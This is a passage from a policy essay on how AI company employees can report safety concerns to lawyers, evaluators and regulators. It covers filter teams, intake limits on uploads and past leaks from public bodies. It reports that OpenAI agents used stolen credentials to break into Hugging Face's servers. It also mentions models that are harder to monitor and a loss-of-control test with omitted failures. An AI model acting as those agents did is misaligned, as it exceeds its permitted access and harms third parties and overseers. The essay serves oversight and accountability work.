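The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA may not use the report to punish them. If it learns of the violation in another way, it can still record a violation but will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and does not show that the person is unfit for the job. The person must also have filed the report within 10 days and committed no other violation in the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

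An AI version would work well for near misses and honest mistakes. Suppose an engineer accidentally gives a model internet access during a test and cuts off the access before the model does any harm. Other companies could learn from how this happened without knowing the engineer's name or seeing the company's code.

It would help the engineer with the 14 failures much less. Without identifying details, the report would read roughly, "A developer left failures out of a published safety test." An auditor could use that to decide what to check for, but no official could use it to demand a particular log. Someone may also have left the failures out deliberately, which aviation-style immunity would not excuse.

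Hiding the source would also be harder than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only about five frontier AI developers, so removing a company's name would hide very little. An AI reporting system could wait until several companies had described the same problem, then publish one combined warning. It would still need to alert companies privately to urgent hazards, and the details in those alerts could expose a source.

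### What a lawyer can receive and pass on

The engineer can tell their own lawyer the whole story in confidence, including the company's name. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential conversations held to get legal advice, and it usually applies from the first consultation, even if the engineer never hires that lawyer. A lawyer in the company's legal department can't fill this role because they represent the company, not the engineer.

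The lawyer can then write to an official on behalf of an unnamed client and relay questions and answers. The SEC already accepts anonymous tips this way, and it requires anonymous whistleblowers to have a lawyer if they want an award. This protects the engineer's name better than a direct email, though the company would still have only six people to suspect.

Privilege covers a person's conversation with a lawyer but not the facts they discuss. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that people cannot refuse to reveal a fact just because they have told it to a lawyer. Handing a log to a lawyer does not make the log privileged, so a court can order the lawyer to produce it. Privilege also does not cover a request for help with a future crime or fraud.

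If a lawyer forwards the engineer's emails to the Attorney General, the emails may lose their privilege. It is safer to write a new document containing only the pointer and the facts the official needs.

Most lawyers can't tell whether 14 failures in 50 runs is alarming or whether a software fault could explain it, but they can hire an expert who can. Since *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a case about an accountant, many American courts have extended attorney-client privilege to an expert whom a lawyer needs to understand the client. But the federal trade secret immunity may not extend to that expert. The lawyer could avoid the problem by giving the expert a table of results with no code.

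A lawyer also has no right to enter the company or inspect its records without starting a legal case, so the report eventually has to reach somebody else.

### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

An outside evaluator has technical skill, and sometimes access, that most lawyers lack. The Hugging Face incident showed what an evaluator can achieve with these. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

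OpenAI asked METR for an independent audit. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had access for six days. They examined internal records and published a detailed report in late August. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the report revealed more about the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved. The investigators described their work as brief.

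Evaluators can also hear things that a company leaves out of its official replies. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The Democrats complain that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August. An evaluator who could talk freely to staff might have heard about them from the two employees.

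### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes what each of them posted about the reasons the company gave them.

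| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way Korbak communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was the job, and Korbak tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Balesni | Hugging Face investigation, and talks between companies on keeping models easy to monitor | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | Balesni never shared company intellectual property, kept managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |
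| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to ABC News, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

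The three deny mishandling information and deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a new OpenAI model that might be harder to monitor. They write that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such models. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Later reports focused on the messaging app Signal. According to reports that Constantin summarises, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* describes a suspicion that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert, which they deny. Nolan cites an earlier Bloomberg report that some of the information was about the architecture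 of OpenAI's infrastructure.

If either description is right, the material could include algorithmic secrets. But disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because both a spy and a careful researcher worried about phone theft would use them. They also erase the record that could have shown which of the two the person was.

OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons by 9 October. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats were still asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. METR declined to comment to NPR. Without the messages or documents, outsiders can't tell whether the three leaked secrets, broke a minor rule, or did what their jobs required. The answer may also differ among them, since the stated reason for Wang's dismissal has nothing to do with METR.

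The law probably would not have helped them even if their account is correct. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thinks there probably should not be one. In the same week as the dismissals, California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. An employee who suspected a violation of law could have reported it to that office with legal protection, but would have had no protection for giving the same facts to METR.

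Bullock's caution makes sense, because anyone can call themselves a safety group. But when a company has invited an evaluator in, the law could reasonably protect staff who stay within the terms of the invitation.

### Written permission to talk to an evaluator

Clear written limits and written approvals would have helped whichever side is right about the dismissals. The limits would have made it easier to prevent the researchers from sharing secrets, and to prove it if they did. Researchers who shared no secrets could have shown a written approval to the company and the public.

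Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, while OpenAI calls the policies clear. Both could be true if the company had a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information but had not decided what METR's investigators were allowed to know. Balesni's redactions raise the same difficulty, because someone who removes sensitive details from a document has to decide what counts as sensitive, and the company may later disagree.

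A permission for the invented engineer's team might look like this:

> Until 30 June, members of the evaluation team may discuss the loss-of-control test with the two METR staff named below. They may share results, dates, numbers of runs and log file names. They may show logs on a company screen but may not send code, model designs or weights. They should use the shared workspace, which keeps all messages for five years. Anyone unsure whether they may share something should first ask the named reviewer, who will answer in writing within one working day. Nothing here restricts reports made to a public authority.

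Under this permission, the engineer could tell METR about the 14 failures without having to judge whether the figure was a trade secret. METR could then read the log on a company screen.

The reviewer should not work for the team under evaluation. Otherwise the manager who left out the failures could also decide whether METR hears about them. If the reviewer refuses a request, METR should be told and be able to take the refusal to someone outside the company. The reviewer should also have a deadline. If the reviewer didn't answer within a day, the engineer could at least give METR the name of the log and let METR ask for it.

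Such rules could slow down an urgent investigation, and a company could write them so narrowly that they kept employees from speaking. METR and Redwood had only six days in the summer, so each one-day wait for an answer would have taken up a sixth of their time. The risk of delay is a good reason to approve whole categories in advance, especially test results, and leave only the doubtful cases to the reviewer. Permission also doesn't make the engineer anonymous, because the shared workspace records who said what. An employee who needs anonymity should start with a lawyer.

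Companies should put accusations in writing too. OpenAI could have told each researcher the rule it accused them of breaking, the date and the document involved, without repeating any secret in the document. The researchers could then have answered a specific claim. If an employee promptly reports an honest mistake, as Wang describes, a company could follow the aviation system and waive the punishment.

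### What companies have changed since

On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols on scope, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. These protocols cover much of what had been in dispute in October.

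Each organisation has a defined task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. This task matches the engineer's complaint most closely, because a reviewer of internal tests might notice that 14 runs were missing. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), and can choose its own priorities within that run. If an employee is worried about a different model, METR could be willing to listen but lack access to the records.

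Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with a right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the lack of attestation limits the conclusions.

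The attestation rule would stop one mistaken employee from putting a false claim into a public report. It could also expose a whistleblower, because Apollo might have to ask OpenAI to confirm the employee's statement. If the engineer instead told Apollo which log to read, and Apollo had access to it, Apollo could count the 14 failures itself and publish the finding without asking OpenAI to confirm anyone's statement.

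Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The dismissed researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations in general. An agreement with four assessors does not establish what employees may say to any others.

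Anthropic had already brought in METR staff in October. Neither arrangement shows whether employees can raise concerns without suffering for it. AIWI compared OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral before the dismissals and found that none published results from its whistleblowing system. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, how they ended, and what share of whistleblowers later left. The last figure would especially help an employee deciding whether to talk, although a company with very few reports might need to combine several years of data to avoid identifying anyone.

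## How can a recipient screen out material it should not hold?

The engineer with the 14 dropped failures sent the Attorney General a short letter and left the logs where they were. A more frightened colleague might upload the whole log folder. The recipient, whether an official, a lawyer or an evaluator, would then hold company secrets they never asked for.

A filter team works separately from an investigation and removes material that the investigators should not see. American prosecutors have used such teams for decades, mostly to avoid reading suspects' conversations with their lawyers. Judges have examined these teams closely, so their rulings are a good guide for an AI reporting office.

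### What a worried employee might send

| Material in the upload | Why it is a problem | What a filter team could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who copies them can run the model | Delete them and note the file's name and size |
| Harness code and settings | They could help a rival | Withhold them, but tell investigators which files exist |
| Login details | A thief could use them to reach the weights | Delete them |
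| Dangerous output, such as weapon instructions | Each extra copy or reader adds to the danger | Pass it to one specialist |
| Colleagues' personal data | It may be irrelevant, or reveal who sent the report | Redact it |
| Messages with the company's lawyers | The company may have a legal right to keep them private | Set them aside for a judge |

Lawyers' messages carry the biggest legal risk. Their attorney–client privilege belongs to the company, so an employee normally cannot waive it by sending them to an official. If investigators read them, the company may ask a court to exclude evidence or remove those investigators from the case. Harness code is not privileged, so investigators can lawfully read it and only have to decide whether they need to.

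### How a filter team works

An AI reporting office could handle the colleague's folder like this:

1. The system encrypts the upload, hashes it and records when it arrived. Nobody opens it yet.
2. The office assigns two or three people who have no part in the investigation and answer to a different manager.
3. They work from written criteria, like those in the table, which the office adopted before the upload arrived.
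4. One of them reads the covering message and immediately gives the investigators what they need to act on, such as the name of the test, its dates and the location of the logs.
5. The team sorts the attachments into files to release, redact, withhold or send to a judge.
6. It logs each decision without repeating the secret. An entry might read, "File 12: harness code, 40 pages, withheld, no test results."
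7. The investigators get the released files and the log. If they think they need a withheld file, they can appeal to someone outside both groups.
8. The team destroys the remaining files by a fixed date.

In a criminal search, the government can return what it should not have taken. An AI office usually can't return an upload to the company without revealing that somebody sent it, so it will have to destroy most of what it withholds.

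### How the Justice Department does it

The Justice Department used filter teams informally until 1995, when Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick made them official in a memo. The memo dealt with searches of lawyers' offices, but Dincher (2023) describes the teams as now common in other investigations too. Under the department's manual, quoted in AGG's *A Tainted Practice*, the team should consist of agents and lawyers with no role in the underlying investigation. They receive instructions before the search and may not tell the investigators anything until the lawyer in charge of the team allows it.

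For years the department borrowed prosecutors from other cases to do this work. Critics pointed out that a prosecutor who wants a colleague to win may take a narrow view of what is privileged. According to the law firm BCLP, the department created a dedicated group, the Special Matters Unit, in 2020.

A court can instead appoint a special master, a neutral person who reviews the documents for the judge, or combine the two methods. Podgor and Metcalf's *The Fox Guarding the Henhouse* (2023) compares the searches involving the lawyers Michael Avenatti, Rudy Giuliani and Michael Cohen, and finds an inconsistent approach that the government largely controls.

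### The Baltimore law firm case

In June 2019, federal agents searched a Baltimore law firm because they suspected one of its partners of obstructing an investigation into a client. They copied the partner's entire email account, about 52,000 messages. Only 116 were to or from the client or contained the client's surname. Many of the others concerned the firm's other clients, some of whom the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting.

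The filter team came from that office's Greenbelt branch, while the prosecutors on the case worked in Baltimore. The team included paralegals and agents from the tax and drug agencies. If it decided a document was not privileged, it could send the document to the prosecutors without asking the firm or a judge.

The Fourth Circuit stopped the team's work in *In re: Search Warrant* (2019). It held that deciding privilege disputes is a judge's job, which a court can't hand to the government, especially when the government is a party to the dispute. The court was also troubled that non-lawyers could make some of the decisions.

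The court also objected to the timing. A magistrate judge had approved the team five days before the search, after hearing only from the prosecutors and before anyone knew what the agents would seize. The court said the judge should have waited for the results of the search and then heard the firm's side. The judge had also shown no sign of weighing the importance of lawyer–client confidentiality. The plan let the team contact the firm's clients directly and ask them to give up their privilege.

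The Fourth Circuit required the magistrate judge to take over the review, return everything unrelated to the client, and check the rest for privilege. The court had recent evidence that filter teams make mistakes, since a team in another Maryland case had improperly given prosecutors thousands of potentially privileged documents.

### Later rulings that accepted filter teams

Two years later a different appeals court approved a filter team with stronger safeguards. Agents had searched a suite of company offices in Miami, including the office of an in-house lawyer. The government's original plan set aside only messages to or from lawyers. A magistrate judge thought this would miss other privileged documents, and ordered a new procedure:

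- The companies looked at the documents before the filter team did. They had 45 days from receiving each batch to release what was not privileged and list the rest.
- The filter team came from outside the branch office running the investigation and did not share an immediate supervisor with the investigators.
- The team could read the listed documents and challenge the companies' claims.
- If the two sides could not agree, the court or a special master decided. Until then, the investigators saw nothing on the list.

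The Eleventh Circuit's *In re: Sealed Search Warrant* (2021) upheld this procedure and called the question "not even close". It found that eight other federal appeals courts had at least sometimes approved filter teams or declined to criticise them. It did not commit to approving any other procedure.

The court also discussed a 2006 Sixth Circuit ruling that rejected a filter team for documents a third party had not yet handed over. The owner can still check such documents before the government sees them. The Sixth Circuit thought a filter team can help protect privilege once the government holds the documents. A whistleblower's upload is closer to this second situation, because the official already has it.

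In a Fifth Circuit case, the government had kept documents that its own filter team considered privileged, in case the investigators later disagreed. According to Ballard Spahr (2022), the court concluded that the government should return them, because a filter team has no practical effect if the government keeps copies. The Federalist Society's *Search Warrants, the Attorney-Client Privilege, and Federal Criminal Rule 41(g)* recounts that the company's lawyers had repeatedly tried and failed to meet the head of the team.

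Trial courts have mostly kept filter teams but changed their rules. Presnell on Privileges' *Fox in the Privilege Henhouse* (2022) describes a judge who thought making courts review everything would be an "intolerable burden", but rejected a plan that let prosecutors decide privilege by themselves. In *In the Matter of the Search of Information Associated with Redacted* (2021), the Northern District of Georgia blocked the government's plan, substituted its own, and let the two sides change it by written agreement. The lawyers' magazine *For the Defense* describes a judge who agreed with the Fourth Circuit that only courts can decide privilege, but let a separate filter team keep the documents.

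### Why the company can't look first

The safeguard that the Eleventh Circuit liked most would put a whistleblower at serious risk. If an AI company had 45 days to look through the upload, it would see exactly which files someone had copied and could probably identify that person.

These rulings concern searches and subpoenas, so they may not bind an office that receives documents from a volunteer. But the company's privilege is the same either way, and an office that ignored it could later lose its case.

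Investigators can respect the privilege without showing the company the whistleblower's upload. They can use the covering message to learn which records exist and then demand the originals. The company's lawyers would review those records before handing them over, as the Baltimore firm could have done if prosecutors had sent a subpoena. Meanwhile, the filter team would withhold anything that might be privileged, and a judge would settle any dispute over the originals after hearing from the company.

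### How the SEC screens whistleblowers' documents

Some tips to the SEC come from lawyers or include lawyers' messages. When the SEC knows that a whistleblower's documents raise a privilege problem, it sets up a filter team. In *Mutiny for a Bounty*, Strauss and Grundfest found almost nothing else on the public record about how these teams handle tips. The SEC appears to staff them with a changing group of its own enforcement lawyers, and outsiders can't tell how closely those lawyers work with the investigators.

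A 2018 court decision describes one case in which the SEC's team used search terms to find potentially privileged documents and set them aside until the defendant agreed that they were not privileged or the court ruled.

Strauss and Grundfest see a contradiction in the SEC's approach. The SEC's rules let lawyers report a client's confidential information in some circumstances, and the SEC says those rules override stricter state laws. If that were certain, the SEC would have much less need for filter teams. Strauss and Grundfest doubt that Congress gave it this power. They want the SEC to warn whistleblowers prominently that it will neither accept nor pay for privileged information, so that filter teams have less to catch. They accept that this could reduce the number of useful tips from lawyers.

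They also point out that material can bypass a filter. Whistleblowers' lawyers who used to work at the SEC send some successful tips directly to enforcement lawyers there. An AI office would need a rule that any official who receives a file by another route must send it unopened to the filter team.

The SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026) encourages staff to search the database of tips for anything related to their cases, which helps them connect complaints about the same company. An AI office should still keep attachments out of any database that many people can search. The manual's handling of banks' suspicious activity reports, which staff must mark and store separately, is a better model. Staff should also consult the SEC's whistleblower office before giving another agency anything that could identify a whistleblower.

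When the SEC agrees to delete a document that a party sent by mistake, it asks the party to acknowledge that versions may remain on the SEC's backups. An AI office could avoid this by keeping unscreened uploads off the systems it backs up.

### Opening files on a disconnected computer

Newsrooms have a similar problem, since an anonymous file may contain a virus as well as a secret. Many of them use SecureDrop, free software that the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains. In its standard form it works like this:

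1. The source connects through Tor and receives a random codename, which also lets them return later to read replies.
2. The source sends a message or a file. The server encrypts it on arrival, but does not hold the key that would decrypt it.
3. A journalist downloads the encrypted file and carries it on a USB drive to a second computer, which never connects to any network.
4. The second computer holds the key, and the journalist opens the file there.

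A virus in the file can't send anything out because the computer has no network connection. A thief who breaks into the server finds only encrypted files, but one who stays unnoticed could read new submissions as they arrive. A newer version of SecureDrop opens files in isolated virtual machines on a single computer, which is more convenient but relies on software instead of a physical gap for safety.

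SecureDrop does not filter what the journalist sees. At an AI office, a filter team would work on the disconnected computer and release only the files it had approved. The investigators would have no access to the machine.

### Limits on what AI staff can send

An AI office can refuse some material before it ever holds it. The simplest limit is to accept only a typed message at first. The button for attaching files would appear after an official had read the message and asked for a particular document. The page could carry a notice like this:

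> Tell us what happened and where the records are. Please do not send files yet. Do not copy model weights, source code or passwords for us, because we will not accept them. If we need a document, we will ask for it and tell you how to send it safely. If the evidence may soon disappear or someone is in danger, say so in your first line.

The notice matters more than any technical limit, because by the time the server rejects a file, the employee has usually already copied it out of the company.

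Limits on file size are very effective at keeping out model weights. SecureDrop accepts files of up to 500 megabytes, so a 2-terabyte checkpoint would take 4,000 uploads, and a 5-megabyte limit would raise that to 400,000. The full logs of the engineer's 50 runs might come to 30 megabytes, so the smaller limit would allow about eight runs per upload. An official could raise the limit for a good reason.

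The office could also accept only plain text, simple documents and images. People can rename files, so the server should check each file's contents. Before storing a file, the server could test how much it compresses, since ordinary text shrinks to perhaps a third of its size and weights shrink much less.

None of this would stop algorithmic secrets that fit into a few sentences. A person has to catch those, so the first reader should be a technical expert who is cleared for the material. If the message mentions weapon instructions, a specialist should open it alone.

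If a strict intake page rejects an employee's file, the employee might put it on a public file-sharing site or give up. The rejection message should confirm that the office has the written report and offer a conversation with a staff member. In the rare case that a file is the only surviving evidence, the office could arrange for the whistleblower to deliver it by hand.

### What filtering costs

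Filtering can be slow. In the Baltimore case, the appeals court moved the review to the magistrate judge 86 days after the search. The engineer's logs are on a 90-day deletion schedule and would be gone 57 days after the engineer's report. The filter team should therefore release the covering message on the first day, so that investigators can order the company to keep the logs while the team reviews the attachments.

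Filters also make mistakes. If the colleague's folder had 300 pages containing secret code and a reviewer missed 2% of them, six pages would reach the investigators. If a second reviewer checked every page and also missed 2%, independently of the first, the expected number would fall to 0.12, or about one page in every eight such folders. In practice, two people with the same training will often miss the same things, and adding a second reviewer lets one more person see the code. A language model running on the disconnected computer could do the second check without adding a person, provided the model did not come from the company under investigation.

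The separation between teams can also fail by accident. Strauss and Grundfest mention badly configured SEC databases that let enforcement staff open memos meant for the people judging their cases. SEC staff have also disclosed material outside the agency by mistake. In a case the SEC brought in December 2012, they gave the other side 11 privileged emails, one of which forwarded a whistleblower's complaint, according to Mondaq's *SEC Inadvertently Produces Whistleblower Complaint but Then Obtains Protective Relief*.

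The most serious danger is that the team withholds the proof. If a software fault did spoil the 14 runs, the fault may be in the harness code that the team withholds, and the company would lose its best defence. Or a manager may have explained the real reason for dropping the runs in an email copied to a company lawyer. A cautious reviewer might withhold that email, even though copying in a lawyer does not by itself make it privileged.

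The team also needs a technical member, because lawyers alone could throw away a settings file without noticing that it lists all 50 runs. The investigators could use the log of decisions to see what the team had withheld, then demand the original from the company or ask to read it in a secure room.

The office should not destroy withheld code too quickly, because the company might delete the original. It could keep the code sealed until the company produces its own copy, for six months at most. The Fifth Circuit's ruling is a reason not to keep lawyers' messages just in case, so a judge should decide early what happens to them.

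## What has leaked from public bodies that held sensitive material?

A filter team can keep harness code away from investigators, but the office still has to store whatever it accepts, and it always holds the engineer's letter. Onward leakage occurs when sensitive material, or a whistleblower's identity, gets out of the body that received it. Hackers can break in, an insider can steal the material, or staff can release it by mistake. The body can also disclose it lawfully, by answering a public-records request, obeying a court order or sharing it with another agency. Encryption may stop a hacker, but it won't prevent disclosure when a court orders the official who holds the key to produce the file.

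### Hackers in a bank regulator's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks, so its examiners know which ones are in trouble. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the agency about unusual activity in staff mailboxes. An intruder had taken over a service account, an account meant for software, and used its administrator rights to read other people's email. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, cite a draft letter to Congress that put the total at roughly 150,000 messages, with access going back to May 2023. The mailboxes belonged to about 103 officials, and nobody had noticed the intrusion for about 21 months.

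The OCC (2025) told Congress in April that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said it had reset every login on its Microsoft systems and tightened supervision of the contractor that ran its email.

According to Banking Dive, JPMorgan Chase paused electronic sharing with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) after the leak, and Bank of America and BNY reportedly held back information too. Citi changed nothing because it had not been emailing classified information. An AI company could also stop sharing files with a regulator after a leak, and a regulator that had just let one company's test logs leak would find it harder to demand another's.

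The OCC also asked the security firm Mandiant to review BankNet, the portal banks use to send it documents, and its system for transferring large files. Ten months later, an outside researcher reported a flaw affecting both. The OCC fixed it the next day and concluded from months of activity logs that only the researcher had gained access and that no data had left the systems. It is unclear whether the flaw existed when Mandiant did its review. The researcher was working under a published policy that invites people to report such flaws, and an AI reporting office could easily adopt a similar policy.

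### Stolen company results at the SEC

Public companies file their financial reports through EDGAR, a system run by the SEC. They can send a test filing first to check that the system will accept it, and some put their real, unpublished results in the test.

Prosecutors allege that two Ukrainian hackers and others stole thousands of these test filings. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* describes one theft. A company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. on 19 May 2016, and the hackers copied it six minutes later. By 3:59 a conspirator had bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company announced its results at 4:02, and the conspirator made more than $270,000 within about a day. The SEC (2019) alleges that traders traded on stolen filings before at least 157 earnings announcements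 and made at least $4.1 million in total.

Clayton (2018), in *Testimony on "Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission"*, told senators that the SEC's EDGAR system no longer stored return copies of test filings. The SEC also stopped collecting social security numbers and birth dates on several forms because it had decided it didn't need them.

### Old chemical-security files

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran an online system where sites holding dangerous chemicals reported their stocks, vulnerabilities and security measures. Sites also submitted the names and birth dates of people to be checked for terrorist links. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into a remote-access device attached to this system and installed software for running commands on the device.

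CISA (2024) found no evidence that the intruder took any data or moved beyond the device. The agency had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. But it could not rule out access, so it notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The files went back to 2007. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, and CISA then blocked industry's access to the system, but took it fully offline only after finding the intruder. The files therefore remained exposed to hackers for about six months after the programme lapsed.

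### Sealed court filings

US federal courts keep sealed documents, some of which name informants, in the same electronic system as public ones. In January 2021 the judiciary announced an apparent breach of that system and told courts to accept the most sensitive filings on paper or on a secure device, and to store them on a computer with no network connection. In August 2025 it announced further protections after what it called escalated attacks. Politico reported that the hackers might have exposed the identities of confidential informants in several districts. The judiciary did not say how many documents the hackers had accessed.

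These breaches matter for AI inspections because a regulator's warrant application may describe the tip. Sealing the application keeps it from the company's lawyers, but someone who breaks into the court's system could still read it. The rule requiring paper for highly sensitive documents is inconvenient but would suit such an application well.

### Charles Littlejohn and the tax records

Littlejohn worked on tax systems at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as an employee of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. The Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations* explains how Littlejohn evaded the agency's controls to steal tax returns. Littlejohn ran broad searches to hide whose records they were for. The IRS watched for large transfers from its computers, so Littlejohn uploaded the returns to a private website, then saved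 them on personal devices, including an iPod.

Littlejohn leaked Donald Trump's tax returns to The New York Times in 2019. In 2020 he took the records of thousands of the country's richest people and gave them to another news organisation, which published nearly 50 articles. He received the maximum sentence of five years in prison and lost an appeal, as Tillman (2026) reported in July in *Trump tax leaker Littlejohn loses appeal of prison sentence*.

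By January 2026 the IRS had raised its count of affected taxpayers to about 406,000, and the Treasury Department cancelled its contracts with Booz Allen. Whitehurst reports that the IRS says it has tightened security. An AI reporting office could remove the opportunity Littlejohn exploited if it gave each reader access to only one case at a time, because a broad search would then find nothing outside that case.

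### When officials expose the people who report

Officials have exposed sources during ordinary work, without any hack or theft. In 2012 The Wall Street Journal reported that an SEC lawyer investigating the trading firm Pipeline had shown one of its executives a notebook supplied by a whistleblower. Nobody had disclosed the whistleblower's name, but the executive recognised the handwriting of Peter Earle, a former employee.

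Britain's Ministry of Defence made a larger mistake in February 2022, when an official emailed out a spreadsheet, thinking that it listed about 150 people. Hidden rows held details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because they feared the Taliban. The ministry found out in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook.

Some disclosures are deliberate and lawful. In spring 2020, St. Louis County, Missouri, asked residents to report businesses that were breaking pandemic rules. It later released the tips in response to a public-records request, and the names and addresses of roughly 900 people who had sent tips ended up on Facebook. The county had never promised secrecy, and it said the records law required the release.

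Sharing between agencies can be harder to predict. In August 2025 the IRS gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. That November a federal judge suspended the arrangement, finding that it probably broke tax secrecy law. If one office shares the engineer's letter with another and a court later rules that it shouldn't have, the people who read the letter will still know the engineer's name.

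### What the secrecy laws cover

| Law | Whom it restricts | What it protects | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | The Commission, national authorities and others who apply the act | Trade secrets, source code, inspections and investigations | Its own penalty for an official who leaks; a duty to tell a company about a breach |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Federal officers and employees | Trade secrets and other confidential business information | State officials, most contractors, and disclosures that another law authorises |
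| SB 53's records exemption | California agencies answering public-records requests | Covered employees' reports, safety-incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Court orders, and sharing with other public bodies |

Article 78 is the only one of the three that regulates how an office stores material. It requires authorities to request only what is strictly necessary, protect it with effective cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality agreement. Other EU laws mostly protect a whistleblower's identity. Separate data-protection rules require the Commission to tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk. Those rules cover personal data, so they would not require the Commission to tell a company that somebody had stolen its harness code.

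The US Trade Secrets Act carries up to a year in prison, and a convicted official must lose their job. Littlejohn faced up to five years because tax records have their own law, which also covers contractors. Congress could pass a similar law for AI evidence. The Trade Secrets Act gives the injured company no right to sue the official, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), though the company can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its secrets. The Act also does not protect the engineer's name, which is not a trade secret.

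SB 53's exemption would have prevented a release like the one in St. Louis, but only for reports from covered employees. Another part of California's records law probably lets the Attorney General withhold a report from someone else at the company. Neither provision stops a judge from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit. If the Attorney General sent the engineer's letter to a federal agency, federal records law would apply to that copy. That law has exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy, but a different official would decide how to apply them.

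### Why these cases give no leak rate

Dividing these leaks by the number of public bodies that hold sensitive material would not give a useful probability, because this section includes only serious leaks that became public. Many offices have presumably kept their secrets for decades, and no one has counted them. Others may be leaking now without knowing it. The OCC's email was already compromised in 2024, but a survey that year would have counted it among the systems with no known breach.

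Even a clean record is only limited evidence that the risk of a leak is low. If an office has operated for *n* years without a leak, the highest yearly risk consistent with that record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After one year, that limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. NASA's aviation reporting system has run for about 50 years and, by its own account, has never exposed an identity, which gives a limit of roughly 6%. These limits assume that the risk stayed the same and that any exposure would have come to light.

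The cases are better evidence about how leaks happen, but they don't show that evidence is safe when it stays at the company. Linwei Ding took hundreds of confidential documents from Google itself, and a company can delete a log that an office would have kept. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of losing a file in a given year and the office has a 2% chance. If the office takes a copy, the chance that at least one of them loses it rises from 10% to 11.8% (1 − 0.9 × 0.98). Leaving the file at the company avoids only the extra 1.8 percentage points. That extra risk may well be worth taking for a page of test results, but almost never for a checkpoint.

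### Holding less and deleting sooner

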